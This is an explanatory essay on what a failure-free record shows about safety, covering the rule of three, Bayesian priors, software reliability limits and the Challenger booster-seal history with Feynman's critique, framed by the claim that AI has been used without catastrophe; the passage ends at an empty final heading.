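# Inferring safety from a record without disasters, in spaceflight and AI

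## What a run without failures can show

People who operate hazardous technology often take a long run of uses without disaster as a sign that it is safe. NASA's space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew, which gave NASA confidence in the design, before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. A similar argument now made about AI is that hundreds of millions of people have used AI systems over several years without a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or an irreversible loss of control.

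A system's track record is the history of its uses and the failures people observed in them. Its exposure to a given kind of failure is the number of occasions on which that failure could have happened, counted in flights, miles, operations or months of service. When the record holds no failures, working out which failure rates it rules out is more useful than dividing failures by uses. That obvious estimate gives a failure rate of zero, which is wrong for almost any real technology.

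### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every use, and one use has no effect on the next. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, so n uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians discard every value of p under which the clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value they keep satisfies

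(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n trials without a failure, the upper limit p of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, or about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) brought the rule to doctors' attention. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies now apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

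| Trials without failure (n) | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% (about 1 in 9) | 12.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% (about 1 in 100) | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% (about 1 in 334,000) | 0.0003% |

Twenty-four trials without a failure are thus compatible with a system that fails about once in nine uses. A moderately dangerous system is even harder to detect, since one that fails once in 35 uses has an even chance of getting through 24 without a failure.

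Surgeons have made claims based on records of about this size. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in these series lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury, but the upper limits ranged from 4 to 120 such injuries per 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series.

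The limit is a worst case, not a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson's *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no harm in the first 100. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 3%, but the true risk is probably much closer to zero. The paper's own formula for a single best estimate, 2/(5n) for n patients, gives 0.4%. The 95% describes how often the procedure would give a limit above the true risk over many repetitions, not the chance that this particular system's risk is below the limit. To say how probable it is that one system is safe, an assessor needs some belief about its safety before the trials begin.

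### Laplace's rule and the starting belief

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave an early answer to that problem. His rule of succession puts the probability of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. If there have been no failures, the chance that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 26 after 24 trials and 1 in 302 after 300. Laplace applied the rule to five thousand years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

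His caveat points to the rule's main assumption. The rule assumes a fixed failure rate and independent trials, but above all it assumes an observer who, before the first trial, thinks every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Hardly anyone starts with that belief. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such an observer gives even odds that the thing fails more than half the time.

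Winkler and his co-authors work through the case of a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make images clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, and Laplace's flat starting belief gives almost exactly the same limit. Winkler and his co-authors then start from a more realistic belief, that the risk is probably about the same as the old agent's, with a 95% chance that it is under 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, the 95% limit falls to 0.11%, and the chance that the next patient reacts is 0.022%.

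The sixteenfold difference between those limits comes entirely from the starting belief. A fair number of failures in the data would outweigh most disagreements about starting beliefs, but those disagreements remain when there are no failures. Whether the old agent's record is a fair guide depends on how much the two substances have in common, which can't be determined from the 167 patients.

### The likelihood ratio

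The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the record supports one hypothesis over another, and assessors can use it without first agreeing on a starting belief. It is the probability of the observed record if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. An assessor multiplies their earlier odds on the first hypothesis by this ratio to get their new odds.

How strong a clean record is as evidence depends on which two hypotheses are being compared. In the contrast agent example, if the new agent is exactly as risky as the old one, the probability that none of 167 patients has a reaction is 78%. If it causes reactions in 3% of patients, the probability is 0.6%. The ratio is about 126 to 1, which is strong evidence against the 3% hypothesis. If the new agent never causes a reaction, the probability is 100%, only 1.3 times the 78% for an agent that matches the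 old one, so the clean record is close to worthless for deciding whether the new agent is an improvement.

The ratio can also fall sharply for a reason unrelated to the number of patients. If the doctors had given the new agent only to people who had tolerated such substances before, even a dangerous agent might have produced a clean record, and a thousand more patients of the same sort would add little evidence of safety. This kind of selection is a confound, which is another cause that would have produced the clean record whether or not the system is safe.

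A large ratio does not settle a question by itself either. One of the co-authors, Smith, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The estimated chance of a positive result was 0.999 if she had the disorder and 1 in 14,000 if she did not, a ratio of about 14,000. But only about 1 newborn in 250,000 has the disorder, so the probability that she had it was 5.3%.

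### Three assumptions

The formulas above hold only under three conditions.

- The trials are alike: every use carries the same chance of failure, including the future uses to which people want to apply the result. Software breaks this condition easily, since its reliability depends on how people use it, a point that *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies to the models behind AI chatbots.
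- The trials are independent: the outcome of one use has no bearing on the outcome of another. A thousand repeats of the same easy case amount to little more than one trial.
- Someone would have noticed a failure if it had happened. Guidance for medical reviewers in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* accordingly has them ask, of any study reporting no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long.

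*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how confident a cautious assessor should be in software after n clean tests, if the assessor suspects that the tests may not be independent. If the software cannot be entirely free of faults, that confidence eventually falls as the clean run gets longer. Intuitively, a very long clean run is also what one would see if each test merely repeated the last.

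### How long a record very low failure rates require

Some systems must fail far less often than once in a thousand or a million uses. Equipment on civil airliners is commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. If a system only just met that requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous operation on one machine.

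Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA's Langley Research Center. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Assuming a constant failure rate, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. A tester with one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years. One failure is also too few for a firm conclusion, since distinguishing the system from one ten times as likely to fail, at ordinary statistical error rates, would take about three failures, or 342 years with 10,000 copies.

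They considered ways around this, including fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from an earlier experiment, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program to reach the target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Some systems rely on redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two given versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would conclude that the versions were independent when joint failures were a thousand times as frequent as they thought. This worry has some experimental support. Knight and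 Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, and more than one version failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that takes one input a day can be tested on a lifetime of inputs quickly if each test lasts a tenth of a second, and about 1.3 years of testing would then be enough. Flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to it.

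Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by starting from an observer's prior beliefs. For an observer with almost no prior belief, a system that has run t hours without failure has an even chance of running another t hours without failure, and about a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10t. To give the system even odds of running a billion more hours without failure, that observer must already have seen it run a billion hours without failure.

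A stronger starting belief can make up the difference only by supplying nearly all the confidence itself. In one example, a team tests a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to claim a 50% chance that it will last a million. The team must have put that chance at 46% before testing, so the test added almost nothing. A good development process does not supply the missing confidence either. By Laplace's rule, a method that has produced ten successful systems out of ten still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing on the next one.

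Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and held that its basic message was still valid. Cheaper computing lets engineers simulate far more hours of operation than they could in the early 1990s, but the weak points then become the simulator and whatever judges each answer right or wrong. They also rejected the fixed ceilings that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what an assessor can claim varies with the system and the evidence available. Aviation guidance has also stayed cautious. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a document that gives no methods for predicting software reliability because those available "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

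Other researchers have tried to make the starting belief less arbitrary. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only part of that belief, for example 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then finds the complete belief that fits this statement and leaves the least confidence after the clean run. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this to the probability that software will go on running without failure.

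These methods keep an assessor from claiming too much, but they do not replace the missing hours. The 2022 work on correlated tests includes the case of a reactor protection system simple enough that it might have no faults. In that case, confidence rises with every clean test but levels off below certainty, at a ceiling that depends on what the assessor believed before testing, not on the number of tests.

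## The shuttle's booster seals, 1981 to 1986

Hot gas reached the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets on at least 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident, and all 24 crews came home. The count comes from a flight-by-flight table in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew about the damage but kept flying while they studied it, and came to treat the safe flights as evidence that the seals could withstand it.

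### The joint and its two rings

Thiokol built each booster in Utah and sent it by rail to Florida in segments, which launch crews stacked. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, a tongue on the rim of the upper segment fitted into a groove on the rim of the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint and sealed the gap between the metal surfaces. A separate joint, also with two O-rings, connected the booster's case to its nozzle.

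A layer of putty lay between the burning fuel and the rings. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty towards the rings and squeeze the air ahead of it. The squeezed air would force the nearer ring, the primary, into the gap. If the primary ring did not seal the gap, the secondary ring behind it would. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any burn on a ring meant the joint was not working as designed.

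Thiokol had based the joint on that of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record, and cited that record in favour of the new joint. But Titan's insulation fitted tightly together at the joint and shielded its single ring, while the shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them. The shuttle joint was also longer, to make room for the second ring, and bent more easily. In March 1984 George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, reminded NASA that Titan had flown over a thousand joints without a failure, but said he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. By the rule of three, a thousand clean joints put the failure rate of a Titan joint below about 0.3%, but they are weak evidence about a joint that behaves differently.

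In September 1977, Thiokol engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times flight pressure. They expected the pressure to press the two sides of the joint together. Instead, the sides bent apart, an effect engineers called joint rotation, and the rings leaked. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Thiokol took the test as a sign that the joint was sound because the same rings had gone through 20 cycles of pressure and release and had leaked only in the last few.

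Marshall, in Alabama, was the NASA centre in charge of the boosters. Two of its engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, called for a redesign of the joint in 1978. Their managers kept the existing design, mainly because Thiokol's full-size motors continued to fire on the ground without a leak. The rings had more protection in those tests than in flight, because the motors lay on their sides and engineers crawled through them to pack extra putty into any gaps.

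In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that joint rotation could leave the secondary ring unable to seal. It stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, and its list of critical parts now included loss of the mission, vehicle and crew as the result of a leak. Part of the case for continuing to fly was that the joint had not leaked in eight ground firings and five flights. Even if all 13 had been alike, that record would have been consistent with a joint that failed about one time in five.

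### What the inspections found

NASA recovered the boosters from the sea and reused them, so engineers could take the joints apart after a flight and look at the rings. The exception was the fourth flight, STS-4, whose boosters were lost at sea. Engineers knew its joints had held, but they couldn't tell how badly the rings had burned.

The first damage in flight came on STS-2, in November 1981. Hot gas burned 0.053 inch off a primary ring in a field joint, the deepest erosion inspectors found on any such ring before Challenger. Marshall blamed a hole in the putty about as wide as a pencil and expected to solve the problem by refrigerating the putty before assembly. No one raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight.

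After the tenth flight, coded 41-B, in February 1984, inspectors found burns on one ring in a field joint and another in a nozzle joint. Thiokol's engineers thought that a hole in the putty let through a thin jet of gas, which burned the ring only until the gas had filled the space in front of it. They calculated that the jet could remove at most 0.090 inch. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch removed still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), far more than the pressure inside a booster. Because the calculated maximum was less than the damage a ring had survived in the test, Marshall recorded that the erosion was no reason to delay later launches. NASA's top-level review approved the next flight on the same grounds.

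The margin between the two figures was 0.005 inch, or about 5%. When the Rogers Commission asked Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, about the margin, he said it was a factor of about two and a half. He was comparing the 0.125 inch that tests had by then shown a ring could lose and still seal with the 0.053 inch lost on STS-2. His larger figure assumed that the worst burn seen in flight so far in a field joint was close to the worst that could happen.

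The approval also changed what NASA counted as a failure. *The Challenger Accident* says the approval replaced a standard of no erosion with one of "acceptable erosion", and quotes Mulloy's view that NASA had "an O-ring erosion problem not a joint leak problem". By the original standard, the joints failed on 14 of the 23 pre-Challenger flights whose boosters NASA could inspect, but on none if only a leak through both rings counts as a failure.

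Flight 51-C, launched in January 1985 with its joints at 53°F, the coldest of any launch until then, had a different kind of damage. Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints before the rings sealed, which engineers called blow-by, and for the first time it heated a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, told the Commission that the grease between the rings had turned black as coal. A ring that has not yet sealed burns much faster because gas streams around its edge, and Boisjoly described a race between sealing and burning away. The 0.090-inch limit did not account for this faster burning, since it applied only to a ring that had already sealed.

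Two weeks later, Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely and that the same thing could happen on the next flight. It still concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Thiokol's engineers argued that such cold was very rare in Florida and that the erosion was within what earlier flights had shown. They also took the heat on the secondary ring as proof that the joint had a working backup, although under NASA's own classification nobody could rely on that backup. By the top-level review, an 18-page analysis had become one page that referred back to the approval given after 41-B.

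In June 1985, Thiokol opened the left nozzle joint from Flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary ring had lost 0.032 inch. Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, Boisjoly's account, says the engineers thought the primary ring never sealed during the two minutes of flight. The secondary ring alone had kept the gas in, which made the flight a near miss.

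Mulloy told the Commission that the 0.090-inch limit was based on the assumption that the primary ring would seal, and that this one had not. Marshall concluded that the prelaunch leak test had been too weak to expose a bad ring, and it raised the test pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was at least suspect for the field joint. Boisjoly had made a similar point in *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, a memo to Thiokol's management dated 31 July 1985. He called the policy of flying "without fear of failure" a mistake, and wrote that if a primary ring in a field joint failed in the same way, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held.

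### Staying within experience

After 51-B, Marshall put a formal constraint on launches because of the nozzle joint, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that the constraint required NASA to ask before each flight whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether earlier analysis still held.

In late 1985, Marshall reported to NASA's top level that the damage on flight 51-I, where gas had burned a nozzle ring in two places, was "within experience base". After 61-A, on which gas had passed the primary rings in two field joints, Mulloy's report similarly called the damage "within previously accepted experience". His report on 61-B listed no anomalies, although both nozzle joints had burned rings.

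This standard grew looser as the damage got worse. Once a shuttle had come home with a burned ring, NASA counted a burn of that depth as within its experience, and a later burn as deep raised no alarm. A joint with almost no safety margin would have met the standard as easily as one with a large margin, as long as neither had yet failed. Commission member Robert Hotz suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight had loosened as the damage increased, and Mulloy agreed.

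Thiokol built a similar assumption into a computer model, ORING, which it first showed Marshall in April 1985. The model used data from flights, ground firings and small-scale tests, and its results indicated that gas was unlikely to burn through a ring that had sealed. *The Challenger Accident* points out that none of those flights or tests had ended in catastrophe, so the model could not have produced proof of a hazard. The small-scale tests supplied some independent evidence, because engineers could vary the putty and the gaps and observe the effect on the rubber, but engineers disagreed about how closely a five-inch motor resembled a booster.

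The apparent rate of ring damage also depended on what people counted. In an August 1985 briefing, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints (about 5%) and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints (about 26%) had eroded. But a crew depends on every ring in both boosters, and 10 of the 18 earlier flights with recovered boosters had some ring damage, counting soot and heat marks as well as erosion. Thiokol and Marshall urged faster work on a redesign and warned that if a primary ring in a field joint leaked, the secondary might not seal. But they concluded that it was safe to keep flying the existing design, provided that every joint was leak-checked at 200 psi.

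On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers used the same record to argue against a launch. They advised NASA not to fly with the joints below 53°F, the coldest on any earlier flight, and the forecast for the next morning was about 29°F. Marshall's managers replied that the link between cold and damage was unproven, since blow-by had also occurred at 75°F. Mulloy said later that NASA would have been taking "essentially the same risk" as it had since it first saw erosion. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger took off with its joints at 31°F. The seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster failed, and the Rogers Commission found no other part of the shuttle that contributed to the accident.

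### The leak check

Besides temperature, the flights differed in how crews had tested the joints before launch. After assembling a joint, a crew pumped nitrogen into the space between the two rings to see whether they held pressure. At 50 psi, the putty could hold the pressure and hide a faulty ring. The problem grew when NASA switched to a new putty in the summer of 1983 because the manufacturer had stopped making the original. Marshall and Thiokol therefore raised the test pressure, first to 100 psi and then to 200.

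The higher pressure was better at exposing a bad ring, but it also blew holes through the putty. At ignition, hot gas came through those holes in concentrated jets and burned the primary ring. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, concluded in April 1984 that raising the pressure might increase erosion. Mulloy agreed under questioning by the Rogers Commission that the check was one cause of the holes. The Commission gave these figures for the nozzle joints.

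| Leak-check pressure, nozzle joints | Flights | Share of flights with damage or hot gas at a nozzle ring |
|---|---|---|
| 50 psi | STS-1 to STS-8 | 12% |
| 100 psi | STS-9 to 51-C, and 51-B | 56% |
| 200 psi | 51-D, and all flights from 51-G on | 88% |

These percentages rest on only a few flights. The 12% matches one flight in eight, which would count STS-4 as undamaged although its boosters were lost. Without STS-4, one of the seven inspected flights at 50 psi had nozzle damage, compared with seven of the eight at 200 psi. If the eight damaged flights had been spread at random among the fifteen, the chance of at least seven being in the 200 psi group would be about 1 in 110. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the pressure may not have been the only cause, because the new putty arrived at nearly the same time. In Thiokol's small-scale tests, rings with no putty in front of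 them were undamaged, which supports the idea that holes in the putty caused the damage. *The Challenger Accident* says that nobody did even an elementary statistical analysis comparing the damage with the pressure.

The leak-test pressure for the field joints rose to 200 psi with flight 41-B. On the nine flights before that, inspectors had found damage in one field joint. The Commission wrote that over half the later flights had such damage, but its table shows six out of fifteen. On either count, the damage became much more common.

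The change in test pressure makes the clean record much shorter than it looks. Crews had checked all the field joints at 200 psi, as they did on Challenger, for only 15 of the 24 previous flights. By the same calculation that gives the rule of three, 15 flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The earlier nine flights could count only if the pressure made no difference to the joint, and the engineers already had reason to think it did.

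### Vaughan and the Rogers Commission

The Rogers Commission blamed the design of the joint and the failure of NASA and Thiokol to respond to warnings about it. It found that they had accepted a growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'", and quoted one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared the reasoning to Russian roulette. It criticised NASA for tracking only damage outside the range of earlier flights, which let a serious problem drop out of the reports. It found that the history presented to headquarters in August 1985 was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

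In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the same events differently, as the normalization of deviance, which is the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because nothing bad has followed. In her account, the engineers and managers made each decision in good faith, and it seemed reasonable to them.

Vaughan attributes this partly to the order of the evidence. A flight with ring damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had found and fixed the cause. After STS-2, for example, the next two sets of boosters that NASA recovered showed no burned rings. Other damage occurred in unusual conditions that engineers did not expect to recur, such as the cold before 51-C. Later the damage became so frequent that it looked normal. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the rings were not a threat.

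The rest of Vaughan's explanation concerns the organisation. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so burned rings did not stand out. Senior reviewers relied on the booster engineers for information and tended to confirm the conclusion the engineers had already reached. Budgets and launch schedules discouraged a long investigation of a problem the vehicle seemed to tolerate. People who had followed every procedure believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. Vaughan also notes that NASA stopped flights for faults it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, which is hard to explain if managers didn't care about safety. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her answer to Feynman's comparison, that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because analysis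 of the damage and the success of later flights had convinced people it was safe to fly.

Vaughan objects that the Commission looked mainly for failings in individual managers. NASA then moved or retired those managers and rewrote its procedures, but the pressures from its budget and schedule remained. *The Challenger Accident* also disputes the Commission's reading, arguing that the Commission dismissed the testimony of Marshall's staff, who had studied the joint and sincerely judged it safe. But it concedes that their confidence "rested on weak engineering analysis".

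The Commission's evidence supports Vaughan on what people believed. The Commission concluded that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers thought the risk from erosion and blow-by was critical, as long as the leak check was done at 200 psi. Boisjoly, one of the strongest critics of the seals, told the Commission that he too had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, by which he meant conditions within the data they had. Mulloy recalled that nobody had recommended stopping flights until the erosion was gone.

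But even though the belief that the joint was safe was sincere, some evidence against it was available before the accident. NASA had known since 1982 that the secondary ring might not seal, and flight 51-B had disproved the calculation of the maximum damage to the seals. Financial incentives may also have made the reassuring interpretation easier to accept. An analysis quoted in *The Challenger Accident* found that Thiokol's contract offered fees of up to 14% of its value for saving costs and delivering on time, but at most 1% for its safety record.

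In an interview two years after the accident, Mulloy said that if the engineers had made one fatal error, it was concluding that NASA could keep flying after 51-B, when gas had destroyed a primary ring and damaged the one behind it.

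## Feynman's Russian roulette and the 24 flights before Challenger

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Appendix F of the Rogers Commission report, Feynman objected to how NASA reasoned from its safe flights. Officials often accepted a risk because an earlier flight had taken the same risk and returned safely. As a result, Feynman wrote, they accepted obvious weaknesses again and again, sometimes without a serious attempt to fix them.

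### Erosion as a warning

Since the designers had expected no burns, Feynman took each one as a warning that the equipment might depart further from its design. The damage varied from flight to flight and joint to joint, and nobody could explain why, so he thought conditions could someday combine to burn through a ring. He compared the safe flights to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette, which is "little comfort for the next".

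Feynman allowed that past survival offered some guarantee only if engineers completely understood the danger. Taken literally, that standard would ground almost every machine, so a more workable one is that engineers must understand the cause well enough to put a limit on how deep the next burn could be. NASA thought its 0.090-inch calculation gave it such a limit, until erosion in the nozzle joint on Flight 51-B exceeded it.

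Officials also claimed "a safety factor of three" when they cleared Challenger to fly. They noted that the burn on Flight 51-C had reached only a third of the ring's radius, while a ring in a test had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to bear three times its expected load without damage, in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than they think. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing.

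The safety factor also depended on which case of erosion officials picked. The ring on 51-B had eroded by more than its radius, so the same arithmetic gives a factor below one.

NASA also had a mathematical model of erosion. Feynman wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" The model assumed that a jet of hot gas struck the ring and that the depth of the burn rose as the 0.58 power of the heat. The exponent came from fitting a line to data on a similar material, and some of those data points were twice the fitted value or half of it. A burn twice as deep as predicted was therefore quite possible, and it would use up much of the safety factor of three. The strength of the jet was also unpredictable because it depended on holes in the putty, and blow-by showed that a ring could fail without burning through.

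### The turbine blades

Feynman wanted to know whether the boosters were a special case, so he looked at the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger. He found the same loosening of standards in the rules for the turbine blades that drove the high-pressure fuel pump.

NASA had started from a rule used by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time to be certified. NASA replaced major engine parts so often that it came to apply the rule to parts instead of whole engines. The FAA also counted a cracked blade as a failure, which gave an extra margin because a blade can run for some time between cracking and breaking.

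Many of the shuttle's blades cracked. Engineers measured running time in seconds at full power. They counted two seconds at the lower power used in flight as one, because they thought blades cracked about half as fast at that power. On this scale, the earliest crack appeared at 1,375 seconds, and the rule then became that no blade could run longer than that.

When anyone objected that the safety factor of two had been lost, defenders of the new rule answered that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that was 1,900. Feynman pointed out that two other turbines that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. The new rule also let a blade run for 1,375 seconds, as long as the one that had cracked, instead of half as long. Even that limit was too high, because inspectors had last found that blade set free of cracks at 1,100 seconds, and the crack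 could have formed at any time between then and 1,375. Later experiments found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Challenger was due to finish its flight with an engine very close to the limit.

NASA then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and that inspectors could find and replace cracked blades between flights. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. NASA changed its standard for the boosters in a similar way, from no erosion to no leak.

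Feynman conceded that NASA might be right about the blades. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds each with a few cracked blades, and none had broken. But if each run counts as one trial, three runs without a fracture are compatible with a fracture rate of up to 63% per run. The risk on a single mission would be much lower, because a mission uses only a fraction of that running time.

Feynman found a better example in the shuttle's flight software. Programmers checked each new line of code, then each module, then the whole system. A separate group then tested it as a suspicious customer would. They treated any error at that stage as very serious, although it could not hurt anyone, and found only about six in the history of the program. Feynman saw no sign of people gradually fooling themselves. But managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests as unnecessary so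 late in the shuttle's history. He warned that even small changes to one part of a program could cause errors in another.

### Testing the comparison with roulette

How much a player learns from surviving Russian roulette depends on what they already know about the gun. Suppose they know it has six chambers and one bullet, and they spin the cylinder before every pull. The risk is 1 in 6 each time, however many pulls they have survived. The player learns nothing about the risk by surviving, because they knew it at the start.

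If the players do not spin the cylinder again, the risk rises with each pull they survive, from 1 in 6 on the first pull to 1 in 5 on the second and 1 in 4 on the third. Turbine blades are more like this, since every second of running brings them closer to cracking.

Now suppose the player thinks the gun is equally likely to hold one bullet or none, and spins the cylinder before each pull. An empty gun is certain to give 24 clean pulls, while a loaded one does so with probability (5/6)^24, or about 1.3%. The likelihood ratio is about 80 to 1, so after 24 clean pulls the player should be about 99% sure that the gun is empty.

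The inference works so well because a loaded six-shooter is extremely dangerous. If the gun had 100 chambers, a loaded one would give 24 clean pulls 79% of the time, and the player's confidence that it was empty would rise only from 50% to 56%. The shuttle dispute was closer to this version, because everyone agreed that some risk existed but disagreed about its size.

The burned seals were evidence of danger that a count of successful flights leaves out. Suppose the player weighs the six-shooter after the 24th pull and finds it heavier than an empty gun should be. If nearly every loaded gun but only one empty gun in a thousand would give that reading, the chance that the gun is empty falls from 99% to about 7%. A burned seal was the same kind of evidence, though less precise.

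Feynman's comparison is about evidence, so it does not depend on whether anyone at NASA knowingly gambled, which Vaughan denies. It assumes that every pull of the trigger carries the same risk, but Challenger's joints were 22°F colder at launch than those on any earlier flight, so its crew faced a risk that earlier crews had not.

### The dispute over the odds

NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if management were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

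Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, since the total included the first flights of new designs. Special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk, so the mature rate gives 1 in 25 per flight.

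NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He also found it inconsistent that NASA rejected the historical failure rate and then cited its own history of success.

Estimates of the risk from the main engines differed just as widely. Rocketdyne, which made them, put the chance that they would cause a mission to fail at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, NASA's management 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his estimate on the engines' record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running time, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that an unknown fault would cause one more in the next 250,000 seconds, which is about 500 missions'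 worth for one engine. He therefore would not put the risk from unknown faults below 1 in 500, and the risk from known faults had to be added to that.

The table gives the chance of 24 flights in a row without the failure in question, if each estimate were correct.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of 24 clean flights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of shuttle, management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| Loss of shuttle, working engineers | 1 in 100 | 79% |
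| Booster failure, from the history of mature rockets | 1 in 25 | 38% |
| Engine failure, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
| Engine failure, Feynman's minimum | 1 in 500 | 95% |
| Engine failure, Marshall's engineers | 1 in 300 | 92% |
| Engine failure, independent consultant | 1 to 2 in 100 | 79% to 62% |

Twenty-four flights without a loss were only 1.27 times as probable on management's estimate as on the engineers'. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have ended up 56% confident in management's. When management's estimate is compared with the 1 in 25 failure rate of past rockets, the ratio is only 2.7. It would have taken about 300 flights without a loss to favour management's estimate over the engineers' by 20 to 1.

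Feynman also argued that if the risk really were 1 in 100,000, NASA would see only a string of perfect flights. If it were much higher, flights would show troubles and near failures, as NASA's had.

Those troubles were strong evidence against management's figure. With ring damage on 14 of every 23 flights, the total risk could be 1 in 100,000 only if no more than about 1 in 60,000 flights with damaged rings ended in disaster. The engineers couldn't explain the damage, so they had no basis for claiming a risk that low.

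The accident was strong evidence against management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. A loss on any one flight is 1,000 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100, so this single failure far outweighed the slight support that 24 successes had given management's figure.

### The flights without damage

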